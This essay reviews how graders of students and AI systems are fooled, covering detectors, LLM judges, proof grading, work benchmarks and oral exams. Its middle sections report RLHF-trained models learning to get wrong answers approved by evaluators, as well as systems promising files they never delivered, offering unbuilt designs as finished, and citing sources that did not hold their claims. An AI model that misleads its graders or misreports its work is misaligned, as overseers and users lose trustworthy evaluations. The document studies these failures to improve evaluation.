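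Some newer detectors wrongly flag far less human writing. *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (2026) tested two of them, GPTZero and Pangram, on university application essays from before ChatGPT's release, and they flagged very few. The error rate was higher per applicant than per essay because each applicant had submitted several. If a detector wrongly flagged 1% of essays and its errors were independent, an honest applicant with four essays would have about a 4% chance of at least one flag.

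Using old essays also avoids a weakness in the Deakin design. Dawson and Sutherland-Smith had to assume that the students who volunteered their work had written it themselves, whereas an essay from before ChatGPT is very unlikely to be machine-written. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (2026) takes the same approach with web pages from before 2022. It measures how often its detectors mistake human text for AI text and the reverse, and corrects its estimates for both errors.

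*Detecting AI-Generated Essays in Writing Assessment* (2026) warns that most detectors struggle with AI drafts that a person has edited, and that accuracy drops sharply on short answers. Times Higher Education's *'Inconsistent' AI detection 'should prompt assessment rethink'* (2026) describes a test on 81 essays in which Turnitin's detector tended to overstate light use of AI and understate heavy use. Sydney has never given detectors to its staff, and The Open University's *Generative AI and Assessment toolkit v2* (2026) advises staff to focus on designing better tasks instead.

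### What an AI evaluator can borrow

A detector of machine-written text doesn't help an AI evaluator, who already knows that a model wrote every answer. The markers' reasons for suspicion look more promising, because many concerned faults of substance, which would make a repair plan bad whoever wrote it. Deakin University's *Buyer beware* (2017) lists the most common reasons from the pilot, which included failing to address the question, leaving out key sections and making poor use of psychological theory. Lines's graders often failed master's essays for misunderstanding the question, and the academics in Medway, Roper and Gillooly's study complained that one of the essays did not answer its question directly.

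But such faults become rarer as the writing improves. At Reading, some of the markers who reported a suspicion did so because the answer seemed too good to be true. Markers had once caught ghostwriters by their mistakes, and suspecting good work instead puts the best students at risk of false suspicion. An AI evaluator can still treat a glaring error as good evidence against a plan, but the absence of errors is increasingly weak evidence in the plan's favor.

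The experimental method carries over better than the markers' skills do. A tester could collect repair plans that read well, try each one on a copy of the broken system, and record which worked. She could then mix the working and failing plans, warn the graders that some would fail, and publish both error rates. A second group without the warning would show how graders behave in ordinary use, and assigning training at random would provide the control group that the Deakin study lacked. The tester would also need new plans whenever models improved, since graders who can spot GPT-4's mistakes may miss those of its successors. The experiment would still measure only whether graders can recognise a sound plan.

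The base rate may also be very different. In the tests by Qi and colleagues, roughly half of the chosen repairs were invalid even after a correct diagnosis. Suppose that half of 1,000 repair plans are faulty and that graders do as well as the Deakin markers did after their workshop. About 86% of their flags would be right, but they would also pass 90 faulty plans along with 435 sound ones, so about one in six of the plans they approved would not work. If 5% of the plans were faulty, about one in a hundred approved plans would not work.

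## Experiments on graders: how wrong answers win marks

The Deakin researchers kept their views on the warning signs private, partly so that ghostwriters could not adapt to them. Developers often unintentionally train language models to adapt to their graders. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people rate a model's answers, a second model learns to predict the ratings, and training makes highly rated answers more likely. If the raters overlook certain mistakes, training can favor answers that contain them.

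### Human graders

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested whether this happens under ordinary training, with no intent to produce a deceptive model. In a reading task, a small model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. Thirty-five evaluators, mostly teachers, writers, editors and college students, had three minutes to decide which answer was right, and earned twice as much if they were correct. In a programming task, ten engineering and computing students had ten minutes to decide whether a program was correct, and could run it on their own test cases. Both groups judged model outputs from before and after RLHF without knowing which was which.

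| Task and source of the training reward | Evaluators' error rate, before → after | Wrong answers approved, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Reading, people's verdicts on similar arguments | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Reading, general preferences of chatbot users | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming, the two simplest official tests | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

In the first row, the share of wrong answers that evaluators caught fell from 59% to 35%, and they made more errors than they would have by guessing at random. Approval rose by 6 to 14 percentage points across the three set-ups, while the share of correct answers barely changed.

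The programming task shows how a wrong answer can get past a careful grader. In a pilot, Wen and colleagues found that people wrote only two or three simple tests per program, so in training the researchers rewarded any program that passed the two simplest official tests, out of an average of 34. After training, some wrong programs passed every test the evaluators wrote, although training had never used those tests. One passed four of them while failing almost three-quarters of the official ones. The programs had also become harder to read, so the evaluators depended more on their tests. In the reading task, the arguments for wrong answers became more consistent and their invented evidence more convincing.

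To check whether RLHF might make answers more persuasive whatever it rewards, Wen and colleagues trained control models on true correctness and had people judge the results on 160 of the 250 questions. Correctness rose, and approval of wrong answers rose much less than it had under the imperfect rewards, which suggests that those rewards were mainly responsible. The control is harder to interpret for the reading task, where training rewarded only the choice of answer. The arguments were therefore generally unconvincing, and many evaluators said they were unsure. The study counted "unsure" as a rejection, which lowers false approvals even when nobody has spotted a mistake.

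The evaluators spent slightly longer on the programs written after training (558 seconds against 540), so they had not become careless. Error rates rose for between 71% and 90% of individual evaluators, depending on the set-up, so the result was not due to a few gullible people. The models were small and are now old, and the time limits were short, so the percentages may not apply to current models or to experts with more time. But the underlying problem can arise whenever what graders approve differs from what is correct and training rewards approval.

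Wen and colleagues also tried to catch the wrong programs with a probe, a method for detecting faults from a model's internal activity. The method had worked almost perfectly on a model that other researchers had deliberately trained to write flawed code, but it did little better than guessing on the RLHF model. A detector that finds planted faults may therefore miss those that arise in ordinary training.

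### LLM judges

Many testers now use an LLM judge because human graders are slow and expensive. They usually check the judge by comparing its verdicts with people's, or by seeing whether its verdict stays the same when they change something irrelevant, such as an answer's length or layout. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Judge Should Know What Changed*, point out that a judge that gave every answer the same verdict would pass the second check. They added a check in which a small edit changes the meaning, so the verdict should change too.

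The judges had to decide whether a scientific claim went further than its evidence. Suppose the evidence supports the claim that a method "may improve performance in this basin". An edit can widen the claim by replacing "this basin" with "all basins", or strengthen it by deleting "may". Harmless edits changed only the formatting, formality or clause order. One family of models wrote the edits and another checked them. Three people then decided whether each edit had changed how much the sentence claimed, without knowing which version was the original. The judges came from other model families, so no model marked its own work.

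The three annotators confirmed 246 of the 288 edits intended to change the meaning and 96 of the 190 intended to preserve it. Chen and colleagues dropped every edit that only added words or detail, because the annotators did not agree enough on whether such additions changed the claim.

Across seven judges and four domains, verdicts stayed the same after 94.5% of the harmless edits but changed after only 31.9% of the edits that should have changed them. Claude Haiku 4.5 changed its verdict most often after these edits (56.1%), and Llama 4 Scout least often (9.3%). On average, verdicts changed after 38.3% of the edits that widened a claim and 26.2% of those that strengthened it. Deleting a hedge such as "may" changed the verdict only 21.0% of the time.

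A changed verdict is fairly good evidence that the meaning has changed, since it was 5.8 times as common after a real change as after a harmless one (31.9% against 5.5%, a likelihood ratio of 5.8). An unchanged verdict is weaker evidence that the meaning is the same, because it was common either way (68.1% against 94.5%). Someone who began with even odds that an edit mattered should lower her estimate only to 42% when the verdict stays the same. A judge like this could easily give a repair plan the same mark if "a restart may clear the fault" were changed to "a restart will clear the fault".

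The 31.9% depends partly on the cut-offs Chen and colleagues chose for the judges' graded scores, which kept verdicts stable on at least 90% of the harmless edits. A looser cut-off would have caught more real changes and raised more false alarms. The figure also covers only one kind of fault, overclaiming. All seven judges were small or fast models, so the strongest current models may do considerably better. Narrower questions may also help. The SREGym judge, which worked through yes-or-no questions, agreed closely with a human expert, although nobody tested it with minimal edits.

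Agreement with people is also less reassuring if a judge could achieve it without understanding the answers. To measure this, Chen and colleagues used simple programs as an uninformed baseline for graders. The programs saw surface features such as length and punctuation but not the content that mattered. On four public collections of paired answers that researchers use to check judges, they picked the answer labelled better 55–67% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. They did best on MT-Bench, whose labels are people's votes. RewardBench's designers had tried to remove the advantage of long answers but overcorrected, so choosing the shorter answer was right 59.7% of the time. The programs came closest to chance, at 54.7%, on RM-Bench, which presents its answers in three styles.

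### Planted errors in olympiad proofs

Mathematical proofs are a hard test for a grader, because one false step can invalidate pages of correct work. Ospanov, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?*, took correct solutions to the six problems of the 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad, which markers score from 0 to 7. They picked a target mark at random and introduced subtle errors that should lower the solution to that mark under the marking scheme. This produced 48 solutions with errors in known places, and two experts graded each one.

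They measured agreement with quadratic weighted kappa:

κ = 1 − (Σ *w*ᵢⱼ*O*ᵢⱼ ÷ Σ *w*ᵢⱼ*E*ᵢⱼ), where *w*ᵢⱼ = (*i* − *j*)² ÷ 49

Here *O*ᵢⱼ is how often one grader gives mark *i* and the other gives *j*, and *E*ᵢⱼ is how often that would happen by chance. Perfect agreement gives 1 and chance agreement gives 0. Because the weights are squared, a disagreement of three points counts nine times as much as a disagreement of one.

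The experts' agreement with each other was 0.76, and their marks differed by at most one point on 85% of the solutions. Ospanov and colleagues tested 20 models and compared 14 of them on these solutions. Agreement was below 0.70 for all 14, even when they had a correct solution and the marking scheme. Without those aids, the best model reached only 0.53. Taking the most common mark from 16 attempts improved agreement by only about 5% over a single attempt, which is consistent with a model tending to repeat its mistakes.

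Three of the four models whose errors the study breaks down were too generous. With a reference solution, a marking scheme and 16 attempts, Kimi K2.5 gave an average of 2.15 points too many out of 7, Qwen3.5-27B 1.81 and Gemini 3 Pro 1.38. DeepSeek V4 Flash was slightly harsh and agreed most closely with the experts.

Ospanov and colleagues reduced overmarking by having a model write a defence of each possible mark from 0 to 7 and then rate how fair the defences were. The model spent more attempts on the promising marks. For Gemini 3 Pro, this raised agreement from 0.45 to 0.63 and cut average overmarking to about a third of a point. The method relies on a reference solution, so it would not help with a problem that nobody has solved.

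The gap between models and experts is uncertain because the study used only 48 solutions to six problems and did not include the strongest models of late 2026. The faults may also be unrepresentative, because people inserted them into sound proofs, whereas a model that cannot solve a problem may go wrong from the first line.

### First Proof

First Proof, a project run by mathematicians, has experts grade the mistakes that AI systems make on their own. Its problems come from research, and the contributors have solved them but not published the solutions. In the third and latest batch, whose results First Proof (2026) released on 14 October, five systems each had 24 hours to work on ten problems without human help. The table combines the list of systems in First Proof's *Third Batch* (2026) with the scores that *Continual Graph Memory and Community Infrastructure for AI-Assisted Mathematical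 Discovery* (2026) gives from the official report:

| System | Models used | Correct solutions out of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| ProofCouncil | GPT-6 Astra and others | 9 |
| GPT-6 Astra | GPT-6 Astra alone | 7 |
| MerLean | GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol | 4 |
| Siege | Claude Opus 5.5 | 3, with 5 problems left unanswered |
| Humanize | Kimi K3 | 0 |

Thirty experts graded anonymised solutions and gave separate scores for correctness, exposition and credit to earlier work. ProofCouncil solved nine problems, but a third of its solutions had negative average scores for exposition, and only four of GPT-6 Astra's ten solutions had adequate citations. A single overall mark would have mixed the quality of the mathematics with the quality of the writing.

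The third batch also introduced negative marks. Correctness scores ran from −1 to 1, and a system that withheld an answer scored zero. If a correct solution earned 1 and a wrong one −1, submitting a solution would raise a system's score on average only if the solution was more likely right than wrong. Siege submitted five solutions and got three right. Every solution from Humanize contained major errors. An ordinary exam doesn't penalize bluffing, but under this scheme a system whose fluent solutions are all wrong scores lower than one that submits nothing.

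First Proof had no formal grading for its first batch of problems, in February 2026, and adopted it afterwards. Anyone could post solutions to the first batch, and mathematicians discussed them on a message board. Harvard's Faculty of Arts and Sciences reports that some of the solutions were nearly impossible to check. In Scientific American's *As AI keeps improving, mathematicians struggle to foretell their own future*, the mathematician Daniel Litt estimates that the models together solved perhaps eight of the ten problems but also produced thousands of pages of "garbage". Some wrong solutions contained a crucial mistake deep inside a tedious calculation, and others overstated a published result they cited.

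*First Proof Second Batch* (Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) describes the more formal test that followed in June. Each contributor supplied a problem with an unpublished proof of at most eight pages. The contributors first tried their problems on several leading models, using a service that kept no record of the queries, and the organisers discarded two problems that followed too easily from published work. Those models solved none of the ten remaining problems. According to Nature, this was the first test to combine research-level questions, problems absent from training data and formal grading by mathematicians.

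The organisers ran four systems themselves: ChatGPT 5.5 Pro, an earlier ProofCouncil, and systems from the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA) and Princeton. These produced 39 solutions, one short of the full set because of a technical fault. About 30 expert referees graded the solutions, two or three to each, with animal names replacing the systems' names. The referees could call a solution essentially flawless, ask for minor or major revisions, or reject it. They counted an error as minor if they would trust a competent mathematician's correction without checking it. A correct and comprehensible proof could not be graded below "minor revisions", however badly written.

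Seven of the ten problems received at least one passing solution, meaning one that was flawless or needed only minor revisions. On two more, the best attempt needed major revisions. No system made substantial progress on the tenth, a problem in metric geometry. Scientific American's *AI scores a ‘C–’ on its hardest math test yet* put the best single system's total at six or seven.

The referees repeatedly remarked that the systems worked through the routine parts of an argument in meticulous detail and passed quickly over the hardest steps. Some solutions justified a key claim by "standard arguments" that they never gave, or by citing papers that did not contain it. UCLA's solution to a probability problem handled the elementary cases correctly, but its main argument relied on a lemma that the referees disproved with a counterexample. Princeton's system, which had technical faults in some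 runs, tried to prove the wrong answer to a problem in computability theory. It added an unnecessary assumption and then spent most of the solution verifying it.

This pattern often fools a grader who checks only a sample of the steps. Suppose a proof has 20 steps and only the hardest is false. A grader who checks five steps at random will miss the false one 75% of the time and see only careful, correct work. A grader who knows which step is hardest can check it first.

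Even a correct proof can be weak evidence of the ability a reader cares about. Richard Schwartz had recently published a solution to a problem about paper Möbius bands, after working on it intermittently for about four years, and he contributed a variant of that problem. He expected that a good graduate student who knew his solution could solve the variant fairly quickly, but that someone who didn't might need years. Three systems solved it, all by adapting his published proof, and several solutions reused his terminology and even his labels without crediting the source. Passing was good evidence that a system could find and adapt a difficult argument, but much weaker evidence that it could invent one.

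First Proof did not measure how often its referees were wrong, because nobody planted proofs with known errors among the solutions. Giving each solution to at least two experts reduces the risk of missing a mistake, but both may skim the same tedious calculation. Machine-checked proofs largely avoid this problem, though few subjects outside mathematics and software allow them.

### Better ways to grade a repair plan

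Most of these methods also work for grading written plans for repairing a server. Graders should have the known cause of the fault, a working repair and a marking scheme. In the olympiad study, such aids raised models' agreement with experts by only 0.06 on average, and a few smaller models did worse with them because they could not follow the reference solution. The tester therefore has to check that the particular judge benefits. A reference should also leave room for other valid approaches. In the second batch of First Proof, one system solved a probability problem with a method that differed from the contributors' and impressed the referees.

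Comparing only the final answer with the reference is too lenient. The developers of one mathematical system used a language model to compare its third-batch results with the published answers, but *Continual Graph Memory and Community Infrastructure for AI-Assisted Mathematical Discovery* cautions that this compared statements and did not review proofs. Similarly, a plan can name the right port for a bad reason and recommend commands that would not change the port.

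To measure the graders, a tester could take a plan that has worked and make two altered copies. One would contain a single damaging change, such as a command that edits the wrong settings file, and the other would only reword the original. Good graders would give the damaged copy a lower mark than the original and the reworded copy the same mark. Altered copies should supplement the mix of working and failing plans suggested earlier, since the probe in Wen and colleagues' study worked only on planted faults.

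The person who sets the task can tell the graders in advance where a weak respondent is likely to fail. First Proof's contributors wrote notes that could serve this purpose. For a problem in tropical geometry, two of them listed three steps and estimated that an advanced AI system had a 60–70% chance of managing the first two, but only a 40–50% chance of giving a clear and correct verification at the end. For the server task, the person setting it might write that finding the wrong port is easy, but changing it without disconnecting customers who are still being served is hard.

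Uninformed respondents should be graded in the same way. The simplest is a null model, which gives the same text in response to every question. A more demanding baseline is a fluent model that sees the question but none of the server's logs. Negative marks for confident errors would lower the baseline's score if the graders can recognise the errors.

These measurements go out of date if developers train a model on the graders' marks, because training may then favor errors the graders miss. The tester would need to measure the graders' error rates again on the new model's answers, and published grades make this easier. *Ramanujan Challenge Results* (2026), which covers an open mathematics competition, released the human evaluation of each submission alongside evaluations by three current models, so that other researchers can see where the humans and models disagree.

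## Surveys and case records: do realistic assignments resist outsourcing?

A grader can only judge what a task asks for, so universities have also tried to prevent cheating by changing the task. One approach, authentic assessment, uses realistic tasks. For example, a marketing student might plan a campaign for a particular bakery using its sales figures, instead of writing an essay on theories of branding.

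Supporters expect such work to be harder to buy, because a ghostwriter can't recycle an old essay and has to learn about the bakery. They also expect it to be better evidence of skill, because it closely resembles the job. Livesey's *Focus on pedagogic research* describes an article that credits authentic assessment with building skills and limiting what essay companies can supply. *How to design low-stakes authentic assessment that promotes academic integrity* (Bui and Feros, 2022) recommends it for assignments that carry few marks. In Spence's framework, supporters are assuming that realism makes faking harder for weak students by more than it makes honest work harder for able ones.

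### What students expect and what they admit

Tracey Bretag, Rowena Harper and colleagues surveyed 14,086 students and 1,147 educators at eight Australian universities. The 6% admission rate mentioned earlier comes from this survey. Students judged how likely contract cheating was on different types of assignment, and educators reported how often they set each type.

According to Times Higher Education's *Lecturers struggling to combat essay mills with assessment design* (2019), students thought cheating least likely on in-class tasks, personalised tasks, vivas and reflections on work placements. Even so, 15–20% of students who had cheated thought cheating likely on these, as did about one in ten of the others. For several common types of assignment, including "real world" tasks, the shares were about one in three of those who had cheated and one in four of the others. Only a quarter to a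 third of lecturers set the first four types even moderately often.

The publisher's summary, *Educators need more resources to tackle contract cheating in universities*, gives lower figures for realistic work: 10% of students thought cheating likely on tasks that build professional skills, and 15% on tasks with no right answer. The figures may differ because the two accounts count different answers as "likely". If the 10% figure is right, professional tasks would look about as safe from cheating as vivas.

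All these figures measure what students believe about other students. Someone who has never sat a viva has had little chance to hear of anyone cheating in one, so rare types of assessment may seem safe partly because they are rare. Many students also seem to have known little about contract cheating. Harper, in *Academic Integrity in Higher Education*, reports that only 17 students used any version of that phrase in their written comments, and one of them asked whether it meant the same as paper mills. Australia's higher-education regulator, TEQSA (2022), still listed the same four types of task in an infographic on academic integrity.

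Some lecturers had set short deadlines as a precaution against cheating, but about a third of students thought cheating was likely on such assignments. Their belief is consistent with what the market offers, as Harper notes that some websites deliver work within an hour.

Harper, Bretag and Rundle (2021), in *Detecting contract cheating*, used the same survey to compare the cheating that students admitted with what staff had detected. Seven of the ten most common kinds that students admitted involved help in exams, according to Times Higher Education's *Cheats ‘exploiting false sense of security’ in exams* (2020), while the ten most common kinds that staff detected all involved written assignments. Students admitted to cheating in multiple-choice tests at more than twice the rate at which staff reported catching it. Campus Morning Mail's *Student cheating that gets missed* reports the researchers'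 explanation that a student can glance at a neighbour's ticked boxes or whisper a letter to a friend.

Practical exams were not secure either. Harper described dental students who smuggled fake teeth into the room. But exams may top the list partly because students sit so many of them, and a whispered answer is a smaller fraud than a bought essay. The survey shows that students sometimes cheat under supervision, but not that supervised exams are less secure than take-home essays.

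### Orders and detected cases

In *Does authentic assessment assure academic integrity?*, Ellis, van Haeringen and colleagues examined 221 orders placed on essay-writing websites and 198 assignments in which universities had detected contract cheating. They assessed the authenticity of each task on five factors: frequency, fidelity, complexity, real-world impact and feed forward (broadly, that students can use what they learn from the task in later work). Students routinely outsourced tasks with all five factors, as well as tasks with some or none.

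Students can therefore pay someone else to do an authentic assignment. This is unsurprising, since realistic work is by definition work that somebody does for a living. Harper lists computer programs, websites, speeches and personal reflections among the things cheating websites sell, and she counts ordinary freelancing sites as part of the market.

The records cannot show whether students outsource realistic tasks less often than essays. The number of detected cases of any type is a product of three quantities:

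cases detected = assignments submitted × share outsourced × share of those that staff catch

Suppose staff detect 90 bought essays among 9,000 submitted, and 30 bought projects among 1,000. That is 1% of essays and 3% of projects, so realistic assignments appear to be outsourced more often. But if staff catch 10% of bought essays and 60% of bought projects, students bought 900 essays (10%) and 50 projects (5%), and realistic assignments appear to be outsourced less often. Ellis and colleagues had only the counts of detected cases, not the submission totals or detection rates.

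Website orders don't depend on detection, but they don't show how many assignments of each type students submitted honestly, or whether the ghostwriter's work was any good. The university records also miss cases that staff suspected and never reported. In the survey, 67% of staff had suspected contract cheating, but 44% did not refer it to a decision maker as policy required, most often because they thought it impossible to prove. To estimate the rate of cheating by assignment type, a university could count its assignments of each type and, as the Deakin researchers did, plant bought work among them to estimate how much its markers catch.

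### Realism for its own sake

A supporter of authentic assessment can give up the claim about security and still defend the method. An essay on branding written in a locked room may be entirely the student's own and still be poor evidence that she can run a campaign. Fawns, Bearman and colleagues (2024), in *Authentic assessment*, argue that authenticity should be weighed with the other aspects of a task's design. They are also cautious about its benefits. According to Future Campus' *Authentic assessment isn’t everything*, they point out that learners assessed in a workplace also perform for their audience to appear competent.

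Realistic assignments might also make students less inclined to cheat. In the survey comments that Harper analysed, students said that recycled, unclear and inauthentic assignments encouraged cheating. This is weak evidence, because students have a motive to blame the assignment, but it gives a university a reason to set realistic work even if a determined student can still buy it.

AI evaluators rarely doubt who produced an answer, so the claim that matters to them is that a realistic task is better evidence of competence than an exam question.

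### Benchmarks built from professional work

OpenAI's *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) contains 1,320 tasks from 44 occupations. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience wrote the tasks, basing them on things they had produced at work. For *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025), the Center for AI Safety and Scale AI bought past projects from freelancers, typically for much less than the original client had paid. Each of the 240 projects in the final set includes a brief, the input files and the freelancer's finished work. Many involve design, architecture, video or audio.

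The five factors that Ellis and colleagues used were meant for students, so they need some interpretation here:

| Factor, as a question about an AI test | GDPval | Remote Labor Index |
|---|---|---|
| Frequency: does the model do such work regularly? | No, each task stands alone | No, each project stands alone |
| Fidelity: do the task and materials match the job? | Largely, but the prompt supplies all the context | Largely, with files from real projects |
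| Complexity: how long does a professional need? | About 7 hours on average | About 29 hours on average |
| Real-world impact: does anyone use the result? | No | No |
| Feed forward: can the model learn from a client's response? | No | No |

The tests are least realistic where a worker would have to find out what the job is. Neither lets the model ask the client a question. When Patwardhan and colleagues cut GDPval's prompts to 42% of their length, leaving out details such as where to find data, GPT-5 did worse because it struggled to work out the context.

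The lack of real-world impact also limits which jobs the tests can include. Mazeika and colleagues left out work that graders would have to wait to evaluate, such as raising a website's position in search results, and work that graders could not easily inspect in a web viewer, such as back-end development. These exclusions would have ruled out work on the company's failing server.

A task's difficulty for people is a poor guide to its difficulty for models. A project that takes a freelancer 60 hours is expensive to outsource to another person, but models succeed about as often on the long projects in the Remote Labor Index as on the short ones. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* gives music transcription as an example of work that a professional can do quickly but models still can't do, while they finish in minutes some coding that would take a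 person hours.

### Graders and scores

On GDPval, experts from the relevant occupation compare a model's work with a professional's without being told which is which. Each comparison takes more than an hour, and the experts agree with each other 71% of the time. On the Remote Labor Index, three evaluators decide whether a reasonable client would accept the model's work as at least as good as the freelancer's. They took 11 minutes on average and agreed 94.4% of the time. Almost all submissions failed, so chance alone could produce that much agreement. Two graders who each accepted a random 2.5% of submissions would agree about 95% of the time.

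Good presentation can earn marks on realistic tasks, as it can on essays. When OpenAI released GDPval, Claude Opus 4.1 had the best results, matching or beating the professional's work in 47.6% of comparisons. It stood out for layout and GPT-5 for accuracy. The Decoder suggests that neat formatting may have swayed the graders. But clients want slides to look good, so some of the marks for formatting were deserved.

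Scores on tests of professional work differ widely, so a claim that a model can do "real work" should specify which work was tested. *What do "economic value" benchmarks tell us?* (Brand and Burnham, 2026) compared three such tests in February. The best model scored 74% on GDPval, 30% on APEX-Agents, which covers banking, consulting and corporate law, and 4% on the Remote Labor Index. *GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and Patel, 2026) describes a newer test in fields such as chip design and cybersecurity, on which the best model scored 12% in November.

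By July 2026 the top score on the Remote Labor Index had risen from 2.5% to 15.8%, with Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 in first place. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 464*, gives 16.1%. Some of the rise probably comes from better testing conditions. Brand and Burnham report that the first models had an hour per project and little of the relevant software, whereas the July models had up to 24 hours, more than 30 professional applications and a second agent to criticise their drafts. The early scores may have understated what the models could do. Anthropic has since released newer versions, which may score higher.

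GDPval's latest rankings are harder to compare with human work because Artificial Analysis' *GDPval-AA v2.1 Benchmark* compares models' work with that of other models, using Elo ratings, the system used in chess. In November 2026, Claude Opus 5.5 led with 1,866, 266 points above the reference model. On the usual Elo scale, Claude Opus 5.5 would win about 82% of comparisons with that model, but the rating does not measure how often it would beat a professional.

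### When the answer is only a description

One project in the Remote Labor Index asked for a floor plan and photorealistic images of a redesigned bathroom. An architect would normally build a 3D model of the room and produce the images from it. GPT-5.5 supplied a good-looking picture from an image generator, but its 3D model was malformed and had no surface textures. A grader had to open the 3D file to find out that the picture was a plausible description of a design that did not exist.

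An LLM judge often misses such things. The Center for AI Safety built one that could open files in real applications, and tuned it until it matched the human pass rate on four earlier models. On newer models it was far too generous:

| Model | Passed by people | Passed by the LLM judge |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 6.3% | 17.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.3% | 18.8% |

The Center for AI Safety attributes this to the judge's difficulty in operating professional software, a weakness it shares with the models it grades. The judge still ranked the models in nearly the right order, so it could help track progress even though it overestimated how much work they could do.

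A realistic prompt is not enough to test competence if the model can answer it in prose. Patwardhan and colleagues found that Gemini and Grok models frequently promised files but did not provide them. A grader who read only the covering message could have missed this. About 90% of the answers on APEX-Agents are text, which is reasonable for a question about whether leaked data counts as personal under European privacy law, because a lawyer would also answer in text, but would not be for a task whose purpose is to change something.

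Artificial Analysis runs two tests that differ in whether the agent can act on the system. In ITBench-AA, an agent examines alerts and other records from a server failure and names the components responsible. The evidence resembles what an engineer would see, but it is an offline snapshot, so the agent cannot repair anything. In EnterpriseOps-Gym-AA, an agent carries out business procedures in working software, and the grader checks what the databases contain afterwards. Similarly, many software benchmarks run tests on the code a model writes.

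Adding misleading alarms and incomplete logs to the engineer's question about the failing web service would therefore make it a better test of diagnosis, but not of repair if the answer is still a written plan.

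## Oral examinations of students: reliability, validity and security

When an assignment asks only for a written plan, an examiner can learn more by questioning the student who submitted it. In a viva, the examiner hears each answer before choosing the next question, so the candidate can't prepare every answer in advance.

Suppose a computing student has submitted a report on how she restored the web service that had the wrong port setting. The examiner asks how she found the fault, and she says she checked which port the program was using. He follows up by asking why she suspected the port and not the firewall. She explains that a request sent from the server itself had also failed, and the firewall, which stands between the server and the customers, could not have blocked it. He then changes a condition and asks what she would have done if that request had succeeded. She says she would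 have checked the firewall next. Finally, he returns to a decision in her report and asks whether she would again restart the service before copying the logs. She admits she wouldn't, because the restart could have erased evidence.

A student who bought the report could memorise how its author found the fault. Preparing for the changed condition is harder because the examiner could have changed many things.

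The right questions depend on whether the examiner doubts the student's authorship or her ability. In *Oral assessment as a safeguard for academic integrity*, Benini, Kennedy and colleagues (2026) describe a "live review" they designed for the University of Limerick to check authorship. Examiners may ask why the student chose a method, or how her conclusion would change without a certain assumption, but they may not ask new questions about the topic. An examiner would need to ask such questions to test a general ability, such as whether the student can repair servers.

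### How repeatable the marks are

A viva covers only a few of the questions an examiner could have asked, and a different selection might have produced a different mark. A reliability coefficient measures how much this kind of luck matters:

reliability = variance of true scores ÷ variance of observed marks

A candidate's true score is the average she would get over many equivalent exams. At a reliability of 0.5, half of the variance in marks comes from differences in candidates' true scores and half from luck, such as who asked the questions. If marks have a standard deviation of 10 points, the typical error in one candidate's mark is about 7 points at a reliability of 0.5 and about 4.5 points at 0.8, a common minimum for important exams.

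Abuzied and Nabag (2023) reviewed 24 studies of structured vivas in health education, in which examiners work from prepared questions or a set marking scheme. Several studies used Cronbach's alpha, which estimates reliability from how consistently candidates perform across the parts of an exam. In one, alpha was 0.80 for a structured viva and 0.50 for a traditional one. Another found reliability of 0.7–0.8 with a structured rating procedure and 0.3–0.4 without it. Both results favor structure, but no other study in the review directly compared the reliability of the two formats. Abuzied and Nabag statistically pooled only students' acceptance of structured vivas, which was 79.8% across 12 studies.

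*Structured approaches to improving outcomes of oral exam* (Torab-Miandoab, Ghafourifard and colleagues, 2026) is a larger review, covering 102 studies in medicine and related fields. Alpha ranged from 0.52 to 0.99, with a median of 0.75. Only 15 of the studies reported agreement between examiners. It ranged from 0.47 to 0.82, and training or standardised questions improved it.

Alpha can also make a viva look more dependable than it is. *Assessment methods in medical specialist assessments in the DACH region* describes the halo effect, in which one quality of a candidate affects the examiner's judgment of the others, and the primacy effect, in which first impressions dominate. If an examiner likes a candidate's first answer and marks all the later ones generously, the marks for different parts of the exam agree more closely and alpha rises, even though the marks are less accurate.

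More questions make a viva more reliable. The Spearman–Brown formula predicts the reliability of an exam that is *k* times as long, if the added questions are comparable:

*r*ₖ = *kr* ÷ (1 + (*k* − 1)*r*)

From a reliability of 0.50 for one hour, the formula predicts 0.67 for two hours and 0.80 for four. *Oral Exams what works and what does not* (Bax, 2014) gives similar figures from earlier research, 0.69 for two hours and 0.82 for four. Four hours of multiple-choice questions had a reliability of 0.93.

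The added time should go to new cases, because a candidate may know one case well and another badly. Torab-Miandoab and colleagues found that it took six to ten cases or examiners to reach a reliability of 0.80. Staudenmann, Waldner and colleagues, in *Medical specialty certification exams studied according to the Ottawa Quality Criteria* (2023), describe a 2003 study by Wass and colleagues of the oral part of a British examination for general practitioners. Each candidate had two 20-minute orals, with two examiners and five topics in each. Reliability across cases was 0.65, and the reliability of the pass/fail decision was 0.85. Wass and colleagues calculated that five orals with one examiner each would raise these figures to 0.78 and 0.92. If each oral still lasted 20 minutes, this would take 100 minutes of examiners' time per candidate instead of 80, so most of the extra coverage would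 come from having examiners work alone instead of in pairs.

A second examiner in the same room helps less than a second case because both examiners hear the same answers. In *Inter examiner reliability of the clinical parts of MRCPsych part II examinations*, which covers 1,546 psychiatry candidates, 773 pairs of examiners agreed moderately on exact marks (a kappa of 0.4–0.5) but well on who passed (0.8). Their agreement can't show whether a candidate would have passed with a different patient or problem.

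Britain later dropped its oral examination for general practitioners, partly over doubts about its reliability. According to Staudenmann and colleagues, the replacements included consultations with actors trained to play patients, and assessment at work. In Miller's terms, the examination moved from "knows how" towards "shows how" and "does".

### What the marks measure

A reliable viva could still reward the wrong thing. Researchers usually test validity by comparing viva marks with marks from other exams. In studies that Abuzied and Nabag reviewed, structured viva marks correlated at 0.52 with multiple-choice marks and at 0.44 with marks in a written theory exam. Traditional viva marks correlated at only 0.20 with the theory exam. But the reported p-values imply only about 50 students, so the difference between 0.44 and 0.20 could be due to chance.

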